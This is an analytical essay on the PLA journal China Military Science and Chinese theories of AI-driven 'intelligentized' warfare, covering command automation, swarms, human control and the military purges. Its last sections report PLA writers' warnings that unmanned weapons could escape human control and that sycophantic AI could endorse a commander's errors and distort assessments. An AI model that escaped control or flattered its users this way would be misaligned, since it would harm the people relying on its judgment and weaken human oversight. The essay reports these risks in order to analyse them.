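# The journal China Military Science and the Chinese military's theory of intelligentized warfare

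## The journal, its publisher and the official adoption of the concept

*China Military Science* (中国军事科学) is a journal of military theory that the Academy of Military Science in Beijing has published since 1988 and runs jointly with the China Military Science Society. The Academy is the highest research institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and of China. Over the past decade the journal, together with the PLA's newspapers and textbooks, has carried a debate about what Chinese officers call intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), meaning war in which artificial intelligence shapes perception, decisions and weapons. Foreign analysts follow the debate closely, partly because the PLA keeps most of its doctrine secret and has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

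### What the journal publishes

Oriprobe's catalogue entry for *China Military Science* lists the two bodies as joint organizers and describes the contents, in machine-translated English, as lengthy high-level military papers. The journal now comes out six times a year. It was still a quarterly in the mid-1990s, according to Pillsbury in *Chinese Views of Future Warfare*, a volume of translated articles, most of them from the journal. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, cites a sixth issue from 2000, so the change had come by then.

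Pillsbury met the editor, Senior Colonel Deng Xiaobao, who said he chose articles from many schools of thought and ran several in each issue on the continuing relevance of ancient strategy. Other officers told Pillsbury that some fifteen of the country's best strategists never published openly, and that no general could write openly about current military issues. Authors had more room to speculate about future war. If officers can write more freely about the future than the present, a large number of articles on AI in the journal is weak evidence of how much attention AI gets in actual planning.

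Most of the journal's authors are officers at the Academy, the PLA's National Defense University and other military institutions. Senior officials also write for it, usually to state an official position. Defense Minister Chang Wanquan opened the sixth issue of 2014 with an article on Asia-Pacific security, and in 2008 a department of the PLA's political headquarters contributed a study of personnel work in operations other than war. Thomas, who reviewed more than 400 of the journal's titles, likens it to the American *Joint Force Quarterly* and *Parameters*, and found regular articles on Sun Tzu, Marx and Mao alongside those on new technology. The American general who wrote the foreword to Pillsbury's book noticed that Chinese authors differed on particular points but had none of the raging debates found in Western military writing.

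Chinese military writers can be critical of their own side. In 2002 the strategist Li Bingyan complained that there was too little science and technology in China's long tradition of stratagem, and urged the PLA to "boldly collect cultural genes from Western military science". Thomas reads this as a reaction to a perception that China had fallen behind in the revolution in military affairs, the change that precision weapons and computer networks had brought to warfare. Much of the later writing on AI starts from the same worry about missing a technological shift.

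### The Academy after 2017

The Academy was founded in 1958 and for most of its history dealt mainly with strategy, doctrine and military history. A reorganization in 2017 gave it laboratories as well, and the PLA transferred to it research institutes that the services and the former general departments had run. In July of that year, Xi Jinping presented the enlarged Academy with its flag. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA.

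The Academy of Military Science's profile of itself (军事科学院, 2021) lists three duties: innovation in military theory, in defense technology and in the organization of military research. Its fields include strategy, information systems, military medicine and chemical defense. It claims 25 members of China's two national academies, six national key laboratories and more than 200 laboratories at military or provincial level. It also advises the party leadership and the Central Military Commission as a think tank.

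As part of the reorganization, the PLA set up the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (国防科技创新研究院) inside the Academy to work on emerging technologies, with separate research centers for AI and for unmanned systems. The publisher of *China Military Science* therefore now employs engineers who build military AI as well as theorists who write about it. The theorists have better access to technical knowledge than they had before, but articles in the journal don't necessarily describe what the engineers are building.

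The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, a second body closer to the top of the military hierarchy, took its present form in the military reforms of 2016. Its director, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, became one of the most prominent official advocates of military AI. In March 2017, during the annual session of the national legislature, Liu argued that AI would speed up the transformation of armed forces and eventually change how they are organized and fight.

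The Academy and the Commission could not count on inventing the technology themselves, because much of China's AI talent works in companies and civilian universities. Military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, people and resources between the civilian economy and the military, was meant to bring the technology into the forces. Xi became chair of a new party commission for the policy in January 2017, and the State Council's national AI plan that July called for civilian and military institutions to share AI research and resources with each other.

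### Which texts carry authority

Foreign accounts often quote "the PLA" when the source is a colonel writing in a newspaper. Burke, Gunness and colleagues, in *People’s Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a report for the American research organization RAND, describe a hierarchy with the party's military theory at the top, the strategic guidelines below it, and operational concepts and doctrine below those. Most of the texts that outsiders can read sit lower still. A rough ranking, from most to least binding, looks like this:

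1. Party guidance and the military strategic guidelines. The supreme leader's military thought comes first, and on that basis the Central Military Commission issues guidelines telling the PLA what kind of war to prepare for. In 2015 the answer was "informatized local wars". The operational regulations that follow from the guidelines also bind the troops.
2. The official terminology (《军语》), a dictionary that Academy specialists help to compile and the PLA issues to the whole force. It fixes what words mean and sets no policy.
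3. The strategy textbooks, above all the two series that share the title *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学). Teams of scholars write them, and senior officers study them.
4. *China Military Science*, where individuals argue a case under their own names before a professional readership.
5. The theory pages of *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The paper's editorials speak for the leadership. Its "Military Forum" page mostly prints short signed essays, which don't.
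6. The journals of military universities, together with those of the individual services.

The ranking of the less authoritative sources is debatable, and an author's post can matter more than the place of publication. The defense minister's 2014 article, for example, counts for more than an instructor's chapter in a textbook. Translators at the US Naval War College tend to judge a text's authority by its publisher. China Maritime Studies Institute (2025) called an article on the Red Sea authoritative because it appeared in *Navy Today*, an official magazine of the PLA Navy. China Maritime Studies Institute (2026) was more careful with an article from *Air Force Military Studies*, a bimonthly of the PLA Air Force's research institute, and presented it as a view of how "some PLA analysts" think. The second wording is safer because official publication shows that editors found a text acceptable,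 not that a command adopted its ideas.

The 2013 and 2020 volumes of *Science of Military Strategy* come from different institutions, though lists often present the 1987, 2001, 2013 and 2020 volumes as editions of one book. The title page of the 2013 volume (军事科学院, *战略学*, 2013) credits the Academy's military strategy research department. The Federation of American Scientists, which posted a copy, noted in *China’s Science of Military Strategy (2013)* that it was the Academy's first revision since 2001. The 2020 volume belongs to a separate National Defense University series, with earlier versions in 2015 and 2017. CSIS, a Washington think tank that has translated the 2020 volume's chapter on deterrence, attributes the volume to the university in *Translation Tag* and calls it a study reference for senior officers. A change between the 2013 and 2020 volumes may therefore reflect a different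 institution and different authors, and doesn't by itself show that the PLA changed its mind.

The two books do differ on technology. The Academy's text describes computer networks as the "nerve centers" of modern forces and the decisive factor in the shift to a new kind of war. It bases joint operations on a networked information system that links the services across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and it gives AI no comparable place. The university's 2020 text came after AI had entered party documents, and it treats AI as its own field of military competition, alongside others such as space, the deep sea and biology.

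### How the PLA commissions theory

The Regulations on Military Theory Work (军事理论工作条例) have governed how the PLA produces military theory since 1 March 2026. The PLA has not published the full text, so Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reconstructed the contents from the Xinhua announcement of 22 January, the defense ministry's explanation and a series of *PLA Daily* articles.

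Under the new system, a theory project is supposed to begin with a need. Units review the problems they meet in operations, force development and readiness, identify where theory has fallen behind, and send their findings up the chain of command for approval. The managing departments then open the project to competition or assign it directly to a unit with an obvious advantage in the field. Each project goes through five stages (initiation, proposal review, implementation, validation and acceptance), with inspections along the way and a ledger of responsibilities and deadlines. Joint groups of recognized experts, peers from the same field and potential users evaluate the work, drawing in part on data from exercises and troop experiments. Party committees have overall responsibility. The regulations make "key clients", the organizations that need the theory, responsible for applying it.

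Two other provisions of the regulations matter for writing about AI. Planners may add topics every year and adjust the program midway, because new technology can quickly make a theory obsolete. The regulations also provide for separate treatment of early "prototype" ideas that might win little recognition at first and prove important later.

*PLA Daily* was blunt about the problems these measures should correct. It named "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration", in Tang's translation, along with barriers between the services and a weak connection between research and operational experience. Xi had called for an advanced system of operational theory as early as 2018 and was still pressing the matter at a conference on theory work in October 2024. Tang infers from this that the problems had persisted, which seems fair. Nearly everything the PLA published on intelligentized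 warfare before 2026 therefore came out of a system that its own newspaper accused of inflating results and letting researchers set their own topics. It is unclear whether a ledger and more inspections will produce better ideas, and *PLA Daily* itself warned that the subordinate rules still to come must not conflict with one another.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Chinese theorists divide the history of war into successive "forms" (战争形态), and the names of the three latest recur in almost every text on AI. According to an essay in *PLA Daily* of 20 June 2019, 解放军报 (2019), the main criterion for distinguishing forms is the technology of the principal weapons. Changes in how forces are organized and how they fight follow from it, and a new form exists once all three have changed in turn. The essay listed four forms to date, which were wars of cold weapons, wars of firearms,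 mechanized war and informatized war. It said that warfare was moving into the advanced stage of informatized war and that "intelligentized" features were growing more obvious, but it did not yet count intelligentized war as a form.

Mechanized warfare is fought with engines and firepower. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田, 2020), a Japanese study of PLA writing on AI, summarizes how the Academy's 2013 textbook explains it. In the textbook's account, war consists of matter, energy and information, and a side wins a mechanized war by using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment.

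In informatized warfare (信息化战争), the third element is decisive. The 2011 edition of the official terminology defines it as war that relies on networked information systems, uses informatized weapons and corresponding methods of fighting, and is fought mainly as a confrontation between systems. Missiles still do the damage, but the side whose sensors, command posts and launchers share information faster can fire first.

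Intelligentized warfare is harder to define. *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a *PLA Daily* essay of 24 November 2026 (张 and 孟, 2026), describes it as war that brings AI and other advanced technologies into every link of operations, with machines handling the quantities and humans making the qualitative judgments. *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争*, published by 中国军网 the same month, distinguishes mechanized, informatized and intelligentized warfare by what each side tries to do faster. Mechanized forces compete mainly in the speed of movement and strike, informatized forces in the speed of the whole combat system, and intelligentized forces in how quickly that system learns and improves during the fighting. In the essay's hypothetical example, a fighter meets an enemy and, within minutes, passes what it has learned to aircraft fighting elsewhere, which update their tactics at once.

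These are working descriptions by individual authors, who disagree about the essence of intelligentized warfare. One sees it in the division of labor between people and machines, the other in the rate of adaptation. 飯田 found that PLA writers also hadn't settled the more basic question of whether the shift from informatized to intelligentized war would amount to a revolution, which they said depended on the future progress of AI.

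Analysts had long noted that no official definition existed to settle such matters. In late November 2026, *PLA Daily* reported that a new edition of the PLA's terminology, which could supply one, was reaching the troops. *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (康 and 贾, 2026), citing the Science and Technology Commission, reports that more than 80 percent of the content has changed since 2011. The new entries it names include "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology". It does not mention an entry for intelligentized warfare or for intelligentization (智能化), the process of building AI into forces, command and equipment. An Academy expert who worked on the edition told 康 and 贾 that it meets the basic needs of joint operations "under future informatized conditions", which is the older vocabulary. The PLA therefore has official terms for some of the machines, but public reporting leaves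 open whether it has one for intelligentized warfare.

### From Xi's call to official policy

The term entered party and state documents well before it had a settled meaning. PLA theorists were seriously studying the subject by 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, and the leadership took it up within two years.

- October 2017: Xi tells the 19th party congress that the PLA must speed up the development of military intelligentization.
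- July 2019: The government's defense white paper states that intelligentized war is beginning to appear. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, singled this out as a new official judgment about the form of war.
- October 2020: A plenum of the party's Central Committee calls for the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and sets a goal for the PLA's centenary in 2027.
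- October 2022: Xi's report to the 20th party congress repeats the formula, asks the PLA to study the characteristics of informatized and intelligentized war, and calls for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.
- July 2026: Xi leads a Politburo session on unmanned and AI technology.

The formula has also appeared in the military's explanation of its budget. On 10 March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, the military's spokesman at the national legislature, named intelligentization among the purposes of the year's increase in defense spending. 郭 (2026) reported in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*, an article for the newspaper *Global Times*, that this was the first time a spending statement had done so. A party plenum in October 2025 had already included the same phrase in its proposals for the next five-year plan.

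"Integrated development" implies that the PLA means to pursue all three processes at once. How far it has come with each is disputed. The 2019 white paper described a force that had not yet completed mechanization, which Thomas dismissed as "a total fabrication" designed to make China look weak. In 2026 the commentator Zhang Junshe told *Global Times* that mechanization was basically achieved, informatization was well advanced and intelligentization had only just begun. Thomas offers little evidence for his charge beyond China's reputation for deception, and armies commonly modernize unevenly, so Zhang's version is easier to believe.

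The guideline, which ranks highest, has changed least. The 2015 version required the PLA to prepare for informatized local wars. Nine years later, in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, the Taiwanese analysts Chai and Hsieh (2024) still described a guideline for winning intelligentized wars as something the PLA might adopt.

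## How Chinese military writers expect AI to decide battles

Two foreign events prompted much of the PLA's early writing on AI. The first was the US Defense Department's announcement in 2014 of the Third Offset, a strategy to preserve the US military lead through AI, robotics, autonomous systems and big data. Kania (2017) found in *Battlefield Singularity* that PLA researchers followed the strategy closely and that it shaped their first ideas about AI in war. They feared another "generational gap" with the American military, or even a "technological surprise attack". The worry later appeared in official policy, when the 2019 defense white paper warned of "technology surprise" (Kania 2020).

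Kania cites several Chinese readings of the Third Offset, including one by Pang Hongliang in *PLA Daily* in January 2016. Major General Wang Kebin, of the General Staff Department's informatization department, had already discussed AI in the second issue of *China Military Science* in 2015. According to Kania, he divided China's "information revolution" into digitalization, networking and intelligentization. Wang treated AI as the last stage of informatization, whereas many later writers make it the basis of a new form of war.

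The second event came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Within weeks the journal's editors published a summary of a workshop on the match and the "intelligentization of military command and decision-making". The workshop was one of several high-level meetings on the subject. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, reports that PLA strategists saw the match as a turning point. They thought it showed that a machine could handle analysis and strategy as complex as those of war, and might find moves that no human would.

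Some PLA writers warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should adopt it only where there was a military need. Go is also an odd model for war, since both players see the whole board and start with equal forces. A workshop summary is not binding, but in August 2016 the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission wrote in the party magazine *Qiushi* that the PLA should use AI in planning and command.

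### One turn of the command cycle

PLA writers often describe command using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model developed by the American colonel John Boyd, and they expect AI to speed up every part of it. The journal published two more articles on the subject in mid-2026, known abroad mainly through a Bloomberg report that Internetua republished in August. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote the first, and scholars from that university and the National University of Defense Technology wrote the second. *PLA Daily* essays from November 2026 explain many of the steps in more detail.

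张 and 孟 argue in their November essay that sensing, which once supplied too little information, now supplies too much. They say algorithms should score each report for reliability and timeliness, discard the noise and pass on a short, ranked list. Commanders would save time by no longer seeing the raw data, but a report that the software wrongly discarded would never reach anyone who could notice the mistake.

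Zhu wants the PLA to understand the situation by gathering huge quantities of combat data and displaying events in real time. Zhang and Meng imagine a continuously updated "battlefield film" that shows the probabilities of what the enemy might do next. They also expect software to find patterns that people miss. For example, it might work out an opposing commander's habits from a mass of intercepted communications. People would be left to make strategic judgments, weigh values and think creatively.

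The writers disagree about whether AI should look for the optimal plan. Zhu wants algorithms to produce it, but Zhang and Meng think this is the wrong goal because the best plan keeps changing as the enemy reacts. They would have the machine quickly list the possible plans, with the odds of success and likely losses for each, and have the commander choose the most adaptable. A good plan ready in five minutes may work better than a perfect one that takes an hour and is based on positions the enemy has since left. The commander can also enter a first intuition, and the machine may recommend the opposite or suggest something new. Zhang and Meng have the better argument, although neither they nor Zhu explain how a commander under pressure should judge whether the machine's odds are reliable.

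PLA researchers had an American precedent for this step. In the 2000s, the US defense research agency DARPA ran a program called Deep Green, which was meant to generate courses of action and predict their results faster than an enemy could respond. Kania found several Chinese analyses of the program.

The theory is least settled on decision-making. Lim (2026) notes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that *PLA Daily* regularly insists AI cannot replace commanders. Yet Zhu wants AI to automate decisions in real time. The second journal article gives machines a more modest role, in which algorithms and big data help commanders process information and draw up plans. This is closer to what the PLA calls human-machine hybrid intelligence, in which machines calculate and propose while humans judge and decide. Liu Guozhi of the Science and Technology Commission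 described hybrid intelligence as the highest form of future intelligence.

盛, 梁 and 宋 (2026) try to reconcile speed with human command in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a *PLA Daily* essay of 12 November on the evolution of combat systems. They propose that commanders set the rules of engagement, the limits of each unit's authority and the terms of cooperation before the fighting. Large numbers of "micro-decision centers" would then act on those rules without waiting for orders. Commanders would still decide, but they would make many of their decisions before anyone knows what the situation will be.

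In the strike itself, AI matches weapons to targets. In August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources in mass air attacks, according to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). Wang Changqing, a designer at the state missile maker CASIC, predicted that commanders would be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time, leave them to guide themselves after launch, or give them extra tasks in flight.

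The last step in the cycle is assessment. 张 and 孟 want the system to correct its conclusions as soon as new facts contradict them, so that the results of one strike update the picture used for the next. Whether the damage serves the operation's purpose is still a matter of judgment, so presumably the commander decides it. Neither of the November essays gives test results for any of these steps.

### Attacking the enemy's system

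The idea of a faster cycle builds on an older theory. PLA writers have long described modern war as systems confrontation, a contest between whole networks of forces, sensors and command. In this theory, a side wins through system destruction warfare, by paralyzing the links and key nodes that hold the enemy's network together. Luo Derong wrote in the journal's first issue of 2017 that such "system sabotage" was the core combat method. Thomas saw a slight shift by 2020 toward fighting the enemy's algorithms, but expected system sabotage to remain important.

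A hypothetical air-defense network with three radars, a command post, two relay stations and eight launchers shows what AI would add. An attacker who goes after the launchers must hit eight separate targets, each providing an eighth of the defender's fire. But if one relay carries the targeting data for six launchers, jamming that relay stops all six from firing until they get data from somewhere else.

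The AI's task is to find the relay. It records which transmitters are active and in what order, infers from the timing which station reports to which, and maps the links, with a probability for each. It then simulates the loss of each node and ranks the nodes by how many launchers would lose their data, allowing for the resources and risk each attack would involve. The commander approves a target. After the attack, the software looks for new transmissions, and if the defenders have rerouted their data through the second relay, that relay moves to the top of the list.

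Human planners can do all of this, but more slowly. The advantage comes from finding the new route before the defenders adjust to it. An article in War on the Rocks similarly describes the PLA's ultimate goal as adapting its own system faster than the adversary can adapt theirs.

Defenders have good countermeasures, however. Launchers with their own radars can keep firing after they lose the network, and false traffic through a dummy relay could cause the algorithm to choose a decoy. 盛, 梁 and 宋 worry about the same weaknesses on their own side. An enemy could poison the data that train a model, deceive its sensors or paralyze the command links, and because the nodes act automatically, one failure could spread through the whole system. They recommend replacing the chain with a mesh of distributed nodes and adding software that detects and isolates faults. 张 and 孟 expect soldiers, drones and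 lower command posts to keep a basic cycle going after the enemy has hit the main headquarters. If the PLA can build such a network, its opponents can too, which would make a quick paralyzing strike much harder.

### Swarms and the cognitive domain

Swarms apply the idea of distributed nodes to weapons. The drones share sensor data and divide the targets among themselves, so losing any one matters little. They can also cost less to launch than to shoot down. Thomas found Chinese writers discussing swarms of "wolves" on land, "wasps" in the air and "fish" at sea. The PLA's official terminology already defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" in the 2010s as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

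The state electronics company CETC flew a swarm of 67 fixed-wing drones in November 2016 and one of 119 in June 2017. Media coverage included a computer-generated film of a swarm searching for a missile launcher and diving onto it. An exhibit in China's Military Museum showed swarms attacking an aircraft carrier. The flights showed that the drones could coordinate their movements, but they are poor evidence of what a swarm would achieve against jamming and a ship's defensive fire.

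Sheng, Liang and Song also think that swarms behave too unpredictably for a defense that relies on advance plans, so only another intelligent system can counter them. Zhu's interest in unmanned systems is partly economic. He lists them with hypersonic weapons and anti-ship ballistic missiles as fields in which a fairly small investment could bring China a large strategic advantage.

Zhu nevertheless expects the cognitive domain, meaning the perceptions, judgments and will of commanders, troops and populations, to matter more than the physical one. He wants the PLA to use AI to stay ahead of an opponent in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. These are different tasks. Feeding false data to an enemy headquarters extends electronic warfare, and its effects may show within minutes. Kania suggested in 2017 that psychological warfare might use big data to profile individuals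 and tailor messages to their emotions. The effect of psychological warfare on a population's will to fight is much harder to measure, so claims about it are hard to disprove.

Some writers have extended the theory to biology. The journal published an article on biological technology in 2016, and Kania (2019) listed "command of biology" and "mental dominance" among the new forms of superiority in PLA theory. NDU Press (2020) also described the idea of command through "brain-machine integration." This is the most speculative part of the literature, and it is better evidence of the range of subjects PLA theorists can explore than of the weapons the PLA is likely to have.

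### The battlefield singularity and the wargames

If every part of the command cycle keeps getting faster, people may eventually be unable to keep up. Chen Hanghui, of the Army Command College in Nanjing, called this point a "singularity" on the battlefield. His article, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game", appeared on China Military Online on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. This is only one officer's web article, but Kania found similar thinking elsewhere and used the phrase as the title of her report.

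Beyond the singularity, machines would do most of the fighting, and people would plan, administer and command without taking part in each decision. The argument is convincing for missile defense and cyber operations, where seconds matter and militaries already automate a great deal. It is weaker for a ground campaign, because a brigade needs hours to move however quickly its headquarters decides, and a few minutes of human deliberation add little delay.

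Senior PLA commanders tend to centralize authority and sometimes bypass intermediate levels to direct small units themselves, a practice known as "skip-echelon command". Kania suggests AI might appeal to them as a way around subordinates they don't trust. The same distrust could also make them reluctant to hand decisions to a machine.

Chinese researchers have tested AI command in wargames. In September 2017 the National Defense University hosted a national contest between human teams and Prophet 1.0, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Prophet won seven to one without human intervention, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led the university's work on computerized wargames, then wanted to build an AI "Blue Force" for officers to train against. Researchers at the university's Joint Operations College later built a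 "virtual commander" modeled on the experience, thinking and personality of human officers, including their weaknesses. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* reports that they confined it to laboratory simulations because China forbids AI to lead its forces.

Prophet's impressive score shows that it has mastered the rules of a wargame. The people who wrote those rules belong to a military with almost no recent combat experience to check them against. Chinese scientists know that moving from Go to wargames is a large step. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, explain that wargames pit unequal sides against each other, include more realistic chance events and demand high-risk decisions. They found that the leading AI methods had limitations and bottlenecks even in wargames, which are much simpler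 than war.

### Ukraine and Iran

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine does not fit the theory well. Russia opened with missile strikes on air defenses and a cyberattack on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, which is roughly what advocates of system destruction would recommend. Ukraine's command survived, partly by switching to other links such as Starlink, and the conflict became a long war of attrition. The huge numbers of cheap drones on both sides support the claims for unmanned forces, although human pilots steered most of them.

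Sheng, Liang and Song argue that an advantage built up before the fighting will not last, and that the longer a war goes on, the more it favors the side whose combat system evolves faster. They keep AI at the center of the theory but drop the assumption that the first blow decides the war. They don't mention Ukraine, but their account of a long war fits it better than the older hope of rapid paralysis does.

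The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 gave Chinese military writers evidence that better supported their views. By 1 April, the Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) had reported an increase in PLA commentary on the American use of AI in war. Later that month, *PLA Daily* published a commentary calling the campaign a "turning point". Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that the commentary described it as the first war in which AI was used at every stage of operations, from intelligence analysis and target identification to planning and assessment. The commentary presented this as practical proof of AI's military value and urged the PLA to move faster, above all on situational awareness and early warning.

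The campaign shows that a modern military can use AI at each step. It is much weaker evidence that AI decides battles, because the United States and Israel had far stronger air forces than Iran and would have been expected to dominate the air war without AI. The campaign also did not test the case that matters most to Chinese theorists, in which two advanced militaries attack each other's data and algorithms.

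According to Kania's 2017 study, Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, a PLA Army commander, hoped that big data and cloud computing would help overcome the "fog of war". A *PLA Daily* essay of 5 November 2026 accepts that AI has made the battlefield far more transparent, but argues that uncertainty has moved into every link of the command chain, where it is harder to see.

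## Human control, nuclear risk and arms control

PLA writers who want a faster command cycle usually insist that a person must stay in charge of it. Their standard position is that machines prepare the options and a human commander makes the decision and answers for it. Lim cites a 2025 *PLA Daily* article that gives the usual reason, which is that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

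This is a convention among writers more than a published rule. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) found no public PLA policy on the subject and noted that PLA authors approach it indirectly. An officer worried about accountability will often summarize Western scholars who share that worry, because recommending policy is the party's prerogative. In 2021, for example, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote a paper on lethal autonomous weapons that cited only foreign publications. They concluded that the best weapon system combines the stability of human judgment with the advantages of automation.

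### In, on and out of the loop

PLA writers use three terms, also common in Western debates, for how much a machine may do alone. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself within limits while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without supervision.

Suppose twenty missiles approach a ship within a minute, and an officer needs ten seconds to assess each one. An officer in the loop can approve six interceptions. An officer on the loop can let the system fire at all twenty, but can check only a few of its choices. That officer can still stop the system if it goes badly wrong, for example by firing at friendly aircraft, but doesn't decide on each target.

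According to Lim, the standard position among *PLA Daily* writers is that commanders may grant machines bounded autonomy as long as commanders keep the authority to intervene. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* summarizes an article in the newspaper that went further. Its author expected technology to drive militaries toward a human on the loop, and treated the human in the loop as an intermediate stage. "Human control" can therefore mean either approving each shot or setting the limits and watching, and readers who assume the first meaning will overestimate how much the PLA has ruled out.

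*PLA Daily* has also printed open disagreement. In a 2021 column that Metcalf translated, a writer named Liang predicted that unmanned systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat. His opponent, Hong, replied that people must keep the "right to fire" and cited the many civilians American drones had killed in Southwest Asia. Human crews operated those drones, so the example illustrates the dangers of fighting from a distance more than the dangers of autonomy. The column endorsed neither view.

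Party control makes delegation harder. Small Wars Journal describes the Chairman Responsibility System, which routes all major military decisions through Xi and concentrates even tactical authority in him. A commander who has to refer decisions upward cannot easily supervise a machine that acts in seconds. Metcalf thinks the PLA's main difficulty is gaining the benefits of autonomous weapons while giving the party the absolute control it demands.

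### How often PLA Daily makes the promise

Lim, a professor of international relations in Tokyo, measured how often *PLA Daily* repeats the standard position. He searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He identified themes using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human.

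| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second group as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The reassurance grew only slightly faster than the number of articles linking AI to command, which Lim reports roughly tripled. It also grew faster than AI coverage as a whole, but much of that coverage has nothing to do with command. Most of the increase probably reflects more writing about AI in command, with only a little reflecting a growing need to reassure.

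Keyword counts show how often a newspaper uses a phrase, as Lim acknowledges. They can't distinguish what an author believes from what editors expect the author to write. One of his search terms was "human-in-the-loop", so the counts could include articles that used the phrase to predict the end of the practice. They also don't show what authority the PLA's software actually has. Lim treats the counts as evidence of a position that the PLA keeps authorizing, whatever its officers privately believe, and the method supports little beyond that.

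### The purge of the commanders

The officers who are supposed to exercise this authority are being purged. On 24 January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The commission, which usually has seven members, was left with only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection. Lim attributes both the purge and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders, and argues that Xi hopes machines will make up for them. The PLA's own newspaper, however, insists that experienced commanders are irreplaceable.

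Later events support part of this. The party expelled both generals in September, and key posts were still vacant, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) quoted a *PLA Daily* editorial that welcomed the expulsions and promised greater "purity and honour". However, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that Xi had put newly promoted full generals in charge of key commands, although acting officers seemed to hold many other senior positions.

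Strictly read, the promise requires only that a human decide, so a newly promoted general would satisfy it as well as Zhang Youxia would. But the purge weakens the human check, because an inexperienced officer who has watched superiors disappear may find it safer to accept a machine's recommendation than to overrule it and take the blame.

Lim's claim about Xi's motives is weaker. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the military was seeking AI decision support and other tools in every domain. The PLA was trying to buy these systems well before Zhang and Liu fell, and its strategists had wanted them since 2016. Distrust of officers may have added to the demand, as the three researchers suggest, but the PLA had enough reason to want the systems without it.

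Lim argues more convincingly that frightened officers exaggerate their units' readiness, and that their reports become the input for software that advises commanders. Systems that depend on sensors, such as those for targeting, are less exposed. The Central Military Commission warned against "fabricated training results" in its disciplinary rules of late 2025. Lim found some 340 articles that linked AI to data quality, and a growing number on fabrication, but none that connected the purge's pressure to misreport with the data that AI would learn from. He acknowledges that censorship could explain this absence. He gives no example of a PLA system that false reports have already damaged.

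### The risks PLA writers do name

Articles in *PLA Daily* discuss technical dangers much more openly. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI, including 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, read the articles for their arguments, so his study includes information that Lim's counts miss.

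The authors warned that unmanned weapons might escape human control, malfunction because of biased training data, or start an unintended war by striking first. Operations might also move too fast for political leaders to contain a crisis before it escalates. Several writers also doubted the data. Machine learning often needs labeled examples, but intercepted communications arrive unlabeled, and a competent enemy mixes false information with the true. Some thought large language models would answer more or less at random on military subjects missing from their training data.

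Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers about as well as American writers do, but not every author is cautious. He describes one sequence in which AI first improves human decisions, then drafts entire operational plans, and finally dominates decisions on the battlefield. Another argument compares the problems of conventional war to horse manure in London, which ceased to matter once cars replaced carriages. The analogy is poor because someone must still answer for the decisions a machine makes. Lim found almost no support in the paper for replacing commanders. Takagi's reading suggests that some authors reject the idea for now but expect it to happen later.

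*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports that many decision-makers are starting to see that AI could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. The paper is based on more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals.

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* called AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users, a "severe threat" to command decisions, as Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and people often rate agreement highly, so the models learn to agree. A model might endorse a commander's obvious error, distort its assessment to fit a choice the commander had already made, and leave out the alternatives.

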